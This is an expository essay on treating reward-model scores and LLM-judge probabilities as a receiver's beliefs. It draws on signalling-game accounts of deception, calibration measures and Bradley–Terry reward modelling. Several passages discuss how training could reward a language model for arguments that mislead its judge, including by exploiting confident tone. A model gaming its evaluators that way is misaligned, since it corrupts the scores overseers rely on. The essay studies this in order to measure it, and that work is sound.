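# Reading reward-model scores and LLM-judge probabilities as a receiver's beliefs

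## Signalling games, credences and calibration

A signalling game is a model of communication between two parties. The sender observes some fact about the world and sends a message. The receiver, who cannot observe the fact, reads the message and chooses an act. The outcome for both depends on the act and the fact. The philosopher David Lewis introduced these games in 1969, and later writers have applied them to alarm calls, mating displays and human language. Part of that work concerns deception and starts from the idea of a misleading message, which leaves the receiver's beliefs further from the truth than they were.

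A language model often writes for another model. A reward model may score its responses during training, and a second language model, prompted to act as a judge, may grade them during evaluation. A researcher who wants to know whether a language model misleads its reader could treat the resulting numbers as the reader's beliefs and apply signalling theory directly. This is sound only if the numbers meet the theory's requirements for a receiver's beliefs.

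### A question with two rival answers

In this example, a question has two rival answers, A and B, exactly one of which is true. A language model (the sender) writes a paragraph (the message) arguing for one of them, and a reward model or judge (the receiver) reads the question and the paragraph. The state is the fact at issue, here which answer is true, and it does not depend on what anyone writes. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1. Since exactly one answer is true, a receiver with credence 0.7 in A has credence 0.3 in B. The receiver's credence before reading the paragraph is its prior, and its credence afterwards is its posterior.

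These terms suit human readers well enough, but the theory has a wider reach. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, a book then still in draft, wanted an account that would also cover bacteria and other creatures with no plausible mental life. He therefore spoke of how a signal changes the probabilities of states, and those probabilities come from the sender's habits. Suppose that A and B are equally likely to be true, and that the language model argues for the true answer 70% of the time, whichever it is. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of A once the model has argued for A:

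P(A | argues for A) = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7

A receiver that has adapted to this sender should raise its probability for A from 0.5 to 0.7, and so lower its probability for B from 0.5 to 0.3. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, points out that when Skyrms says a signal "changes" probabilities, he means only that the probability of the state given the signal differs from its probability without the signal. We can calculate the 0.7 without looking inside the receiver. The sender can make honest mistakes, because the calculation uses only how often each message accompanies each state, whatever the reason.

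### Skyrms's account of deception

On the traditional philosophical analysis, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause her to have a false belief. This excludes a large poker bet, which can create just enough doubt to make an opponent fold without giving him an outright false belief, and an insect whose colouring misleads predators without any intention. Skyrms's definition requires neither intention nor an outright false belief. In the published version of his book (2010), which Fallis and Lewis quote at length in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, a signal carries misinformation if it moves the probability of a state "in the wrong direction", either by lowering the probability of the actual state or by raising the probability of some other state. (This is Peter Lewis, not David Lewis.) Deception is misinformation that the sender sends systematically and that benefits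 the sender at the receiver's expense.

Skyrms measures benefit and expense against what each party would have got if the receiver had known the true state for certain. If B is true and the model's argument for A lowers the receiver's credence in B to 0.3, the message is misinformation. It is also deceptive if the model regularly does this, gains more than it would have with a fully informed receiver, and leaves the receiver worse off than full information would have.

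A problem with Skyrms's definition appears in one of his own examples, which has three states. Fallis and Lewis present it as a story about an imaginary species whose females are terrestrial, amphibious or purely aquatic, in equal numbers. The male chooses where to mate. Aquatic females can mate only in the water. Terrestrial and amphibious females both do best on the beach, where the female gets a payoff of 10 and the male gets 8. The male would get 10 if he took terrestrial females to dry land and amphibious ones to the water, but then the female would get only 2. Terrestrial and amphibious females send one signal and aquatic females send another, and a male who receives the shared signal does best to choose the beach.

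When an amphibious female sends the shared signal, the probability that she is terrestrial rises from 1/3 to 1/2, even though she is not terrestrial. She gets 10 and the male gets 8, whereas disclosure would have given her 2 and him 10. Her signal therefore meets every condition of the definition. Skyrms used a game of this kind to argue, against Kant, that universal deception is possible.

Godfrey-Smith is not persuaded, arguing that "to tell half the truth is not to tell a half-truth." The shared signal amounts to "terrestrial or amphibious", which is true but less specific than what the sender knows.

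### The cup game

Fallis and Lewis turn this complaint into a counterexample. A street performer hides a ball under one of three cups and lets a player turn one over. The player finds the third cup empty, so her credences go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). Suppose the ball is under the second cup. Her credence that it is under the first, a false state, has risen, so the empty cup counts as misleading by Skyrms's test. Yet she has only ruled out a place where the ball is not, and her credence in the true location has risen by the same factor.

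The male's beliefs shift in exactly this way when an amphibious female sends the shared signal, so if the empty cup isn't misleading, her signal isn't either. Such shifts are common because probabilities must sum to 1. When evidence rules out one false possibility but not another false one, the remaining one normally becomes more probable.

Skyrms's test also gives stranger results. Suppose the first of three states is true and the receiver starts with equal credences in all three. A shift to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) counts as misleading because credence in the second state rises. The shift straight back also counts as misleading, because credence in the third state rises. A move from (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) on to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) is misleading for the same reason, even though the two steps together take the receiver from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), raising credence in the true state and lowering it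 in both false ones.

Fallis and Lewis replace the test with a simpler one, under which a message misleads if and only if it makes the receiver's credences less accurate. Fallis (2015) had already argued, in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, that Skyrms's senders merely fail to make the receiver as well informed as she could be. Fallis and Lewis accept that, under their test, some sneaky signals no longer count as deceptive once receivers have adapted to them. One example is the mating signal that certain fireflies imitate to catch prey.

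On this account, a signal can rule out a falsehood and still mislead. In a variant of the story, terrestrial and amphibious females each send their own signal 7/9 of the time and the other's signal 2/9 of the time. When an amphibious female sends the terrestrial signal, the male's credences in (terrestrial, amphibious, aquatic) go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (7/9, 2/9, 0). He has correctly excluded "aquatic", but his credence in the truth has dropped from 1/3 to 2/9. To weigh the gain against the loss, Fallis and Lewis compare both distributions with a third, (2/3, 1/3, 0). This third distribution is no more accurate than the starting point, because it gives the truth the same 1/3 and puts the remaining 2/3 on a single falsehood. The male's actual posterior puts even less on the truth and more on the same falsehood, so it is less accurate still, and the signal misleads him.

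With two states, this reasoning is unnecessary. Any probability the true answer loses goes to the false one, so the receiver becomes less accurate by every reasonable measure. The running example has two states, so the direction of the change is easy to determine.

Fallis and Lewis also revise the other half of the definition. They drop the requirement that the receiver suffer, since people tell white lies for the listener's own good and the receiver's loss doesn't explain why a sender sends the message. They keep the requirement that the sender benefit, but the benefit must help explain why the message is sent. In one of their games, a misleading message gives the sender a payoff of 4. Skyrms would count that as a benefit, because the sender would have got 0 if the receiver had known the truth. But an uninformative message would have given the sender 12, so a sender who keeps sending the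 misleading one seems to be making a mistake. Fallis and Lewis look instead for a reason for the message to persist, such as a payoff above the sender's average, which in standard models of evolution makes a behaviour spread.

### How far a credence is from the truth

To say how much a message misleads takes a measure of inaccuracy. Two are in wide use. If p is the credence in the true state, the log score is

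−ln p

and the Brier score, in its simplest two-state form, is

(1 − p)²

Both are zero when the receiver is certain of the truth, and higher values are worse. Godfrey-Smith derives the first by representing the truth as a distribution that gives 1 to the actual state and 0 to the rest. He then measures its distance from the receiver's credences with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of distance in information theory and the one Skyrms favours. Every term except the one for the actual state is zero, which leaves minus the logarithm of the receiver's credence in that state.

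Now suppose B is true, and the model's paragraph for A lowers the receiver's credence in B from 0.5 to 0.3. The log score, using natural logarithms, goes from 0.69 to 1.20, which is worse by 0.51 nats (0.74 bits). The Brier score goes from 0.25 to 0.49. Some writers add the squared errors for both answers, which doubles the figures to 0.50 and 0.98. McCutcheon notes that with only two possibilities the two errors are equal, so it is more common to count just one.

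Both scores are suitable for judging probabilities because they are proper, meaning that no one can improve their expected score by reporting something other than the actual chance. The proof for the Brier score is short. If an answer is true with chance q and the receiver gives it probability p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), which is zero only at p = q.

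The Brier score and the log score differ in how they treat confident error. The Brier score cannot exceed 1, while the log score grows without limit as the credence in the truth approaches zero. A fall in that credence from 0.05 to 0.01 is about three times as bad as a fall from 0.5 to 0.3 by the log score (1.61 nats against 0.51), but only about a third as bad by the Brier score (0.08 against 0.24). So even with two answers, where everyone agrees on whether a message misled, the choice of score can change which of two messages counts as more misleading.

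With three or more states, the scores can also move in opposite directions. Suppose the player in the cup game starts out suspecting the second cup, with credences (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), and the ball is under the first. She turns over the third cup, finds it empty, and moves to (1/3, 2/3, 0). Her log score improves from 1.39 to 1.10, but her Brier score, summed over the three cups, worsens slightly, from 0.875 to 0.889, because all her misplaced credence is now on the second cup. With the Brier score, the new test of misleadingness would therefore classify the empty cup as misleading.

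Fallis and Lewis have used cases of this sort to argue that the Brier score is a poor measure of accuracy, a conclusion that Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, calls "somewhat hasty". In the score's favour, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* presents two sets of conditions on inaccuracy measures, each of which singles out the Brier score. The dispute doesn't affect questions with only two possible answers, but it can matter for a judge that chooses among "A", "B" and "tie".

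### Calibration and ranking

An accuracy score applies to one credence about one state, whereas calibration applies to many credences together. A receiver is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives probability 0.8, 80% turn out true, and likewise for every other probability it uses. The receiver in the running example is calibrated. When the model argues for A, the receiver's credence in A moves to 0.7, and A is true in 70% of such cases. A calibrated receiver can still be misled quite often, since in the other 30% of cases the model has argued for the false answer and the receiver's credence in the truth has dropped to 0.3. On average the receiver still gains from listening, with a mean Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 if it had ignored the model and stayed at 0.5.

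The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts the cases into bins by stated probability, takes in each bin the gap between the average stated probability and the fraction that turned out true, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |fraction true − average stated probability|

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that the result depends on how the evaluator draws the bins. They also stress that calibration is separate from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that always states 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help pick out its errors. The standard measure of this ability is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right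 answer gets a higher number than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

Three imaginary receivers show how the measures can give different results. Each receiver reads ten answers, one to each of ten questions, and gives every answer a probability of being right. Five of the answers are right and five are wrong.

| Receiver | AUROC | ECE | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every answer 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
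| Gives right answers 0.9 and wrong answers 0.8 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.325 |
| Gives 0.8 to five answers, four of them right, and 0.2 to the other five, one of them right | 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 |

The second receiver never ranks a wrong answer above a right one, so it is the one to consult when choosing between two answers. But its probabilities are so inflated that its Brier score is worse than that of a receiver that knows nothing. Its ECE also depends on how the probabilities are binned. If 0.8 and 0.9 share a bin, the average stated probability is 0.85 against a true fraction of 0.5, and the ECE drops to 0.35 with no change in the receiver.

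This matters for misleading messages because the calculation of 0.51 nats above treats 0.5 and 0.3 as probabilities. If answers that a receiver scores at 0.3 turn out true nearly half the time, a fall from 0.5 to 0.3 is a much smaller loss than it looks.

### What reward models and judges do

Developers use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good response. In the usual procedure, which Lambert (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, annotators choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers then take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number for a whole response, and train it to give the preferred response the higher number. During reinforcement learning, the language model being trained writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model towards responses that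 score well. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several candidate responses. A judge is a language model, with no special layer, that receives instructions, a question and one or more responses, and writes a verdict. Researchers use judges to compare models in evaluations and to produce preference data in place of human annotators. With one widely used prompt, which Lambert reproduces, the judge chooses the better of two responses based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail.

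Reinforcement learning also gives the sender's benefit a definite meaning. In the methods Lambert describes, an update makes a response more likely if its score is above average and less likely if it is below. Fallis and Lewis use a similar evolutionary rule to separate deceptive signals from accidents. If arguments for the false answer regularly earn above-average scores, training will produce more of them, even if nothing in the model resembles an intention to deceive.

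Reward models and LLM judges appeal to researchers who want to measure deception because they output numbers, which can easily be collected before and after a message, thousands of times over. A biologist cannot ask a firefly how probable it thinks a mate is, so she has to calculate a probability from how often each signal accompanies each state, or guess one from behaviour. People's credences are a little easier to learn, but a fold in poker is still compatible with a wide range of them. A judge's probabilities for its next word exist by construction, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe, and a researcher can also ask the judge to state a probability in words. Fallis and Lewis allow, in a footnote, that it may make sense to speak of deceiving simple machines.

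A judge's output, however, comes from its own training, whereas the 0.7 in the running example followed from the sender's habits by Bayes' theorem. A judge reading the same paragraph for A might give A a probability of 0.95, and we could detect the difference only by comparing its probabilities with the true answers over many questions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that researchers who use language models as judges generally rely on the models' confidence being calibrated without making that comparison. They also reviewed the public reports on recent releases from nine model families and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures.

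## What makes a number the receiver's belief about the world

A number from a judge or reward model can be well calibrated without being a belief about the question. Suppose a reward model predicts how often annotators will choose the first of two responses, and when it gives 0.8, they choose that response 80% of the time. The 0.8 is a well-calibrated probability of the annotators' choice, but it doesn't establish which answer to the question is true.

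In the running example, a number is the receiver's belief only if it is about a definite proposition, obeys the rules of probability, exists both before and after the message, changes in response to evidence, and guides what the receiver does.

### Five conditions

An inaccuracy score compares a credence with the truth of a claim, so it needs a claim that can be true or false, such as "A is the true answer". "This paragraph is good" qualifies only once someone settles what "good" covers. Even when the claim is clear, it can be hard to tell which number is the credence in it. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, point out that a language model assigns probabilities to tokens, the words and word fragments it might write next, whereas credences attach to propositions. Some rule has to connect the two, and they find fault with each rule they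 try. Using the probability of "Yes" leaves out other ways the model could agree, such as "sure" or "absolutely". Adding up the probabilities of all the words of agreement includes these, but irrelevant words such as "triangle" also have some probability, so agreement and disagreement sum to less than 1. Dividing agreement by the total for agreement and disagreement makes the two sum to 1 but ignores "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" and a 12% probability of "probably" into one credence.

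Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, defend nearly the same formula that Keeling and Street reject. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and define

credence in p = P(assent) / [P(assent) + P(dissent)]

Keeling and Street exclude replies like "I am quite sure that p" because such a reply is appropriate only if the model already has a high credence in p, so a measure of credence should not count it. This is a reasonable way to deal with words like "probably". They also raise a harder problem: the probabilities change when the same question is worded differently. If one wording gives 0.7 and another gives 0.55, a fall from 0.7 to 0.55 after a message is little evidence that the message changed the model's belief, unless the wording stayed the same.

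The number must also obey the rules of probability, so the credences in a claim and its denial must sum to 1. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and B is true. A receiver gives A 0.7 and B 0.6 before reading the paragraph, then 0.8 and 0.65 afterwards. The log score improves because the credence in B rose. But the credence in A rose by more, and the Brier score summed over both answers worsens from 0.65 to 0.76. If the two credences summed to 1, both scores would improve whenever the credence in B rose.

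Hofweber and colleagues treat the rule as a norm of rationality and not as part of the definition of credence, so a believer who breaks it still has credences, but irrational ones. For models fine-tuned to be truthful, they support the norm with a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce: for any credences that break the probability rules, some credences that obey them are more accurate whatever the truth is. The receiver that gives A 0.7 and B 0.6 would be more accurate with 0.55 and 0.45, which lowers the summed Brier score from 0.45 to about 0.41 if A is true and from 0.65 to about 0.61 if B is. Hofweber and colleagues are probably right about belief in general, since people break the rule too. But a measure of misleadingness needs a single answer to whether the receiver moved closer to the truth, and incoherent numbers may not give one. This is a practical problem, since *Superficial Beliefs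 in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites research suggesting that models' reported credences do not satisfy the basic axioms.

Telling whether a message misled a receiver requires the receiver's credence both before and after the message. A receiver with credence 0.3 in the true answer may have come down from 0.5 or up from 0.1, and the message misled it only in the first case. In a signalling game the prior comes from how often each state occurs, but with a judge a researcher has to obtain it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, note that a standard language model starts each new conversation with no memory of earlier ones. The two readings can therefore come from separate fresh runs of the same model, which is impossible with a human reader. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs at different times ought to be related, but misleadingness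 requires only that both credences exist.

A receiver's number must change with evidence to count as its belief, because no message could mislead a receiver whose number stayed at 0.5 whatever it read. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that language models show high confidence when given evidence that fits the question and low confidence when the evidence is irrelevant, though they depart from Bayesian norms. Hofweber and colleagues doubt that evidence is yet a clear notion for language models, which do not perceive the world. They discuss changes of belief that come from fine-tuning or directly editing a model, which they see as done to the model from outside. Text in a prompt is a different case. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model may temporarily update its beliefs on what it reads there, and in a signalling game a message is evidence because it accompanies some states more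 often than others. The condition should also be weak. A credence that responds to a confident tone as well as to good evidence is still a credence, and a sender could exploit the tone.

Finally, the number has to guide what the receiver does, because a message benefits its sender only through the receiver's act. Suppose a judge gives B a probability of 0.9 but prefers the paragraph for A because it is better written. A sender rewarded for the verdict would gain nothing by changing the 0.9. Herrmann and Levinstein call a similar requirement "use" and suggest testing it by altering a model's internal states. In their example, a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. A researcher then shifts its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards "false". If the model now recommends holding up a newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation.

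### Why accuracy is not a condition

A number can be inaccurate and still be a receiver's belief. A message misleads by making the receiver's credences less accurate. If only accurate numbers counted as beliefs, a badly misled receiver would no longer have beliefs about the question, and a receiver that could never be wrong could never be misled.

Herrmann and Levinstein put accuracy first among their four criteria for a belief-like representation. The others are coherence, use, and uniformity, which means that the same method of reading the representation works across subjects. They require accuracy only where the model ought to be right given its training, and compare identifying a model's beliefs to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. An interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining, but makes no such assumption about quantum computing.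 Their main reason for requiring accuracy is that true beliefs should help explain why language models perform so well.

This kind of accuracy helps to establish which proposition a number is about. If a judge's number for "Paris is in France" is no higher than its number for "Paris is in Japan", there is little reason to read it as a credence in either. But a number can pass this test without measuring truth, because on well-settled facts, what is true coincides with what most Westerners believe. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes, small separate models that read a language model's internal states, to tell true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann later added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, so the probes were detecting something other than truth.

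None of this requires the receiver to be right about A and B. Harding proposes that a representation must be capable of misrepresenting. Herrmann and Levinstein consider this condition redundant, because anything that represents a claim as true or false can get it wrong.

### Thin and demanding notions of credence

Skyrms's "probabilities of states" do not have to be anyone's credences. Fallis and Lewis adopt his wording and explain in a footnote that these are the probabilities from the receiver's standpoint, even if the receiver has no credences. From the standpoint of a sender who has seen the state, every probability is 0 or 1. The best argument for this thin notion is that it lets one theory cover bacteria, fireflies and poker players, and a biologist can apply it without first deciding which of them have minds.

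The thin notion runs into difficulty when a receiver has not adapted to its sender. Fallis and Lewis assume that the receiver's strategy is the best response to the sender's, as if the receiver knew the sender's habits, so none of their examples of deception depends on an ill-informed or irrational receiver. They also discuss fireflies that imitate a mating signal to catch prey. When this mimicry was new, the signal misled males by making a mate seem much more probable than a predator. To get this result, the probabilities have to reflect the senders the males had adapted to, rather than those they now faced. A judge may be in the same position, since its training data came from many writers other than the model it is grading.

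Keeling and Street ask for much more. They distinguish a behaviourist reading, on which credences are constructs that a theorist derives from an agent's choices, from a mentalist one, on which they are real mental states that, together with how much the agent values each outcome, cause its behaviour. In their view, researchers who attribute credences to language models mean the mentalist kind, because they hope to learn how a model processes a question and whether it is honest. Their best argument is that a model could learn to print calibrated probabilities by copying a calibrated person, in which case its numbers would not be evidence of any confidence of its own. They conclude that language models may plausibly have credences but that the evidence is inconclusive. Even internal states that track truth might be something else, such as desires whose strength happens to correlate with what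 is true.

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model for a more practical reason. A person who would rather receive a dollar if P is true than a dollar if Q is true presumably thinks P is more probable. A language model can't collect the dollar, so they doubt that its behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, have since tested behaviour directly. They gave nine models up to 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for chronic kidney disease, judging whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and predicting which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average. For each case they collected three probability assessments and 13 decisions. They inferred a single degree of belief from some of these answers and used it to predict the others. With the most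 capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, and one stated probability achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Results were much worse for weaker models.

Some of the decisions posed one problem in three forms. In the first, the model had to act if the probability exceeded one third. In the second, it had to decide whether to act when a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm. In the third, it could take a bet that would gain two points or lose one. The correct threshold is one third in all three. Weaker models used different thresholds for different forms and were often more reluctant to act when the decision was a bet, but the strongest models showed little of this. So bets can be informative even when they are hypothetical.

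This is the consistent choice behaviour that Keeling and Street say a behaviourist would need. It doesn't establish a mental state, and Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. A study of misleading messages can proceed without establishing one, provided that the number predicts what the receiver will do outside the situation in which it was elicited. The new results are encouraging on this point for strong models. But Smolin and Wilder infer one degree of belief for each case, and a researcher studying deception needs two, one without the message and one with it.

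### "Is this response correct?"

Showing a judge the paragraph and asking, "Is this response correct?" elicits a belief about the message. The judge can't have a prior for that belief, because there is no response to have a credence about before the model has written anything.

Suppose the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 when it sees the paragraph for A, and 0.6 when another run of the judge sees a paragraph for B. The judge can be coherent even though these add up to 1.3, because they are credences in different claims after different messages. The two numbers alone don't show which paragraph misled the judge, because that also depends on its prior. If its prior in A was 0.5, each paragraph moved it towards the answer it argued for, and the one for the false answer misled it. If its prior in A was 0.8, the paragraph for A was so weak that it lowered the judge's credence in A. That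 paragraph then misled the judge if A is true and brought it closer to the truth if B is true.

If we ask the judge in advance how likely the next response is to be correct, the answer is a belief about the sender's reliability rather than a prior over the state. For the sender in the running example, the right answer is 0.7. The sender can also change whether "this response is correct" is true by arguing for the other answer, while a state in a signalling game stays the same whatever the sender writes.

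The researcher can fix this by asking the judge whether A is the true answer, with A spelled out in full, instead of whether the response is correct. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" means the same thing before and after the judge reads a paragraph, and the paragraph doesn't affect whether it is true. If the judge's credence in it falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the paragraph has misled the judge. The question about the response also brings in matters other than the answer, such as the reasoning. If a paragraph reaches the right answer through a false step, a strict judge could reasonably answer "No".

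Even when the claim is named, other things still influence the judge's number. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer that appears as their own earlier output than in the same answer from a user. With a fixed proposition, though, a researcher can compare how far each presentation moves the judge from the same prior. An essay that makes thirty claims has no single proposition to ask about, so someone has to choose which claims to test before measuring whether the essay misleads.

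### Who the receiver is

A male firefly both reads the signal and acts on it. When a language model learns from a reward model, the reward model reads the paragraph and scores it, but a separate training process acts on the score. The score is modeled on choices that human raters made earlier about other responses. Later, a user reads what the finished model writes.

The training process acts but has no credence in A. If a true paragraph and a false one receive the same score, the process treats them alike, because it gets no other information about which is true.

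The reward model does read the paragraph, but Hofweber and colleagues give a reason to doubt that its score expresses a belief about A. They hold that a state is a belief only if being false makes it defective. For example, it is a mistake to believe falsely that you are the head chef of a French restaurant, but not to imagine it. When a reward model is trained only to predict preferences, a high score for the paragraph arguing for A is a mistake if the raters would have disliked the paragraph, but A being false does not make the score a mistake. Hofweber and colleagues are more hopeful about the language models that training produces. If raters reward truthful answers, truth may become a standard for these models' internal states, though they concede that the standard may really be what the raters believe is true.

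The raters have beliefs, but they never read this particular paragraph. If it would have misled them, a reward model that imitates them perfectly will score it highly, as it was trained to do. Calling the reward model deceived would attribute to it an error that the raters would have made. The raters might also have recognized that the argument was flawed and chosen the paragraph for its style, and the score would look the same.

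A single judge model can both read the paragraph and give the verdict, but it is unclear whether the receiver is the model or one run of it. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times and sampled several probabilities after each piece of reasoning, for 25 answers per case. About half of the variation in answers to the same case came from differences in the reasoning. Two runs of the same judge can therefore have different credences before either has read a message. If a researcher takes the prior from one run and the posterior from another, some of the difference may come from the reasoning rather than the paragraph.

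Researchers who worry about deception usually have the user in mind, and the user's credences can be very different from the judge's. Suppose B is true and the judge's credence in it is 0.95. The paragraph for A might lower that to 0.93, a loss of 0.02 nats. The same paragraph might move a user with no prior opinion from 0.5 to 0.3, a loss of 0.51 nats, about 24 times as much. The judge's figure would accurately describe the change in the judge's credence but greatly underestimate the harm to users. The training update uses the reward score and not the user's credence, so the reward score is the number to examine when predicting which paragraphs training will encourage.

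## Turning Bradley–Terry reward scores into probabilities

A reward score can be any real number, so it cannot be used directly as a credence, which must lie between 0 and 1. But reward models usually learn from comparisons, using a formula that converts the difference between two scores into a probability. Whether that probability can serve as a credence in A depends on how human or automated raters chose between the responses in the training data.

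### The model and its training loss

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952, and others have since used it to rank sports teams from the results of their matches. Each team has a strength, and the probability that one team beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths. In reward modelling, two responses to the same prompt take the place of the teams. If their scores are r₁ and r₂, then

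P(response 1 preferred to response 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

For each pair in the training data, the loss is

−ln σ(score of chosen response − score of rejected response)

The Bradley–Terry loss is the log score applied to a prediction of which response the rater chose. It is 0.69 when the two reward scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower. Because the log score is proper, a reward model minimises its expected loss by predicting how often raters would choose each response.

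Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a response in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison, so the reward model has to infer its score from similar responses. In one public contest between chatbots, by contrast, 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model's strength could be estimated from its own record. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network can recover the true differences between scores if there are enough comparisons and the true reward is sufficiently smooth.

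Large score differences are the hardest to estimate. The predicted rate at which raters choose the higher-scored response is 99.3% at a gap of 5 and 99.9% at a gap of 7, so it takes many comparisons to tell the two gaps apart. If a pair has only one label, its loss keeps falling as the gap widens, from 0.13 at a gap of 2 to 0.02 at a gap of 4. Training can therefore push scores further apart than the data justify, which makes the resulting probabilities too extreme.

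### The prompt constant

Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the differences between the scores, so the predicted preferences and the loss stay the same. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) note in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that any function C(x) of the prompt x can be added to the scores in this way. The amount added can therefore differ between prompts, and the training data contain no information about it.

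Applying the logistic function to a single score doesn't give the probability of anything, because adding the same constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves the training loss unchanged. A score of 2 would become 0.88, but if all the scores for that prompt were 5 lower, the same response would score −3, which would become 0.05. For the same reason, a score of 4 for an answer about history and 1 for an answer about chemistry don't show that the history answer is more likely to be right.

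Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to compare only responses to the same prompt. They argue that comparing responses across prompts would give more reliable labels, because the responses would usually differ more in quality and raters find large differences easier to judge. Such comparisons would also leave one unknown constant for the whole reward model instead of one for each prompt. The chemistry and history scores would then be comparable, but the remaining unknown constant would still keep a score from being a probability.

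Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two responses' scores is the log-odds that the first wins a comparison with the second. To turn those log-odds into a credence about the world, we need an account of what makes a response win. The three simple accounts below all assume that only correctness affects the labels, although raters also respond to style, length and much else.

### Raters who follow their beliefs unreliably

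Suppose a rater has credence c₁ that response 1 is correct and credence c₂ that response 2 is, and tends to choose the one she thinks more likely to be correct, but makes slips. A simple way to write this is

P(rater chooses response 1) = σ(β(c₁ − c₂))

where β says how closely her choices follow her credences. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always picks the response she believes in more. Sun and colleagues use the same device to represent annotators of different ability. Comparing this with the Bradley–Terry formula gives

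r = β × credence + constant

The score rises linearly with the rater's credence, but the slope, β, is unknown. With β = 4, credences of 0.9 and 0.6 produce a gap of 1.2, and the rater chooses the first response 77% of the time. With β = 10, the same credences produce a gap of 3, and she chooses it 95% of the time. A gap of 1.2 could therefore mean that her credences differ by 0.3 (if β = 4) or by 0.12 (if β = 10). More preference labels would not distinguish these cases, because the choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the difference in credence. That would require asking raters for their credences or finding β in some other way.

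The slips may come from differences between annotators rather than one annotator's inconsistency. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry formula by assuming that every response has a fixed value, each annotator adds their own bias, and the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution. The 77% is then the share of annotators who would choose the response. If the differences were normally distributed, the formula would be one that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, so the logistic curve is partly a convenience.

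*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) aims to predict the spread of human opinion by fitting a distribution over many reward functions. Predicting this spread is sensible for questions of taste, but it doesn't answer questions of fact.

### Labels from an answer key

Developers get preference labels from people, language models, or automatic checks against a known answer (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, *RewardBench 2*, 2025). For example, a program might draw pairs of responses, keep only the pairs in which exactly one response matches an answer key, and mark that response as the winner.

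Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the two responses are right, given everything a reward model could learn from reading them, and suppose that whether one is right tells us nothing further about the other. Response 1 wins if it is right and response 2 is wrong, which has probability p₁(1 − p₂). Response 2 wins with probability p₂(1 − p₁). Among the pairs that the program keeps,

P(response 1 wins) = p₁(1 − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)]

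Dividing the top and bottom by (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) leaves only the odds, p/(1 − p), of each response:

P(response 1 wins) = odds₁ / (odds₁ + odds₂) = σ(ln odds₁ − ln odds₂)

So on this account

r = log-odds of being right + constant

The score now reflects whether a response is right rather than what raters prefer, and there is no β to estimate. But the unknown constant can still hide large differences in probability. Suppose two responses have probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 of being right. Their odds are 9 and 1.5, so the ratio is 6 and the gap between their scores is ln 6, or about 1.79. Two responses with probabilities 0.10 and 0.0182 have odds of about 0.111 and 0.0185, which give the same ratio and the same gap. The reward model can therefore give both pairs identical scores, even though both responses in the first pair are probably right and both in the second are very likely wrong.

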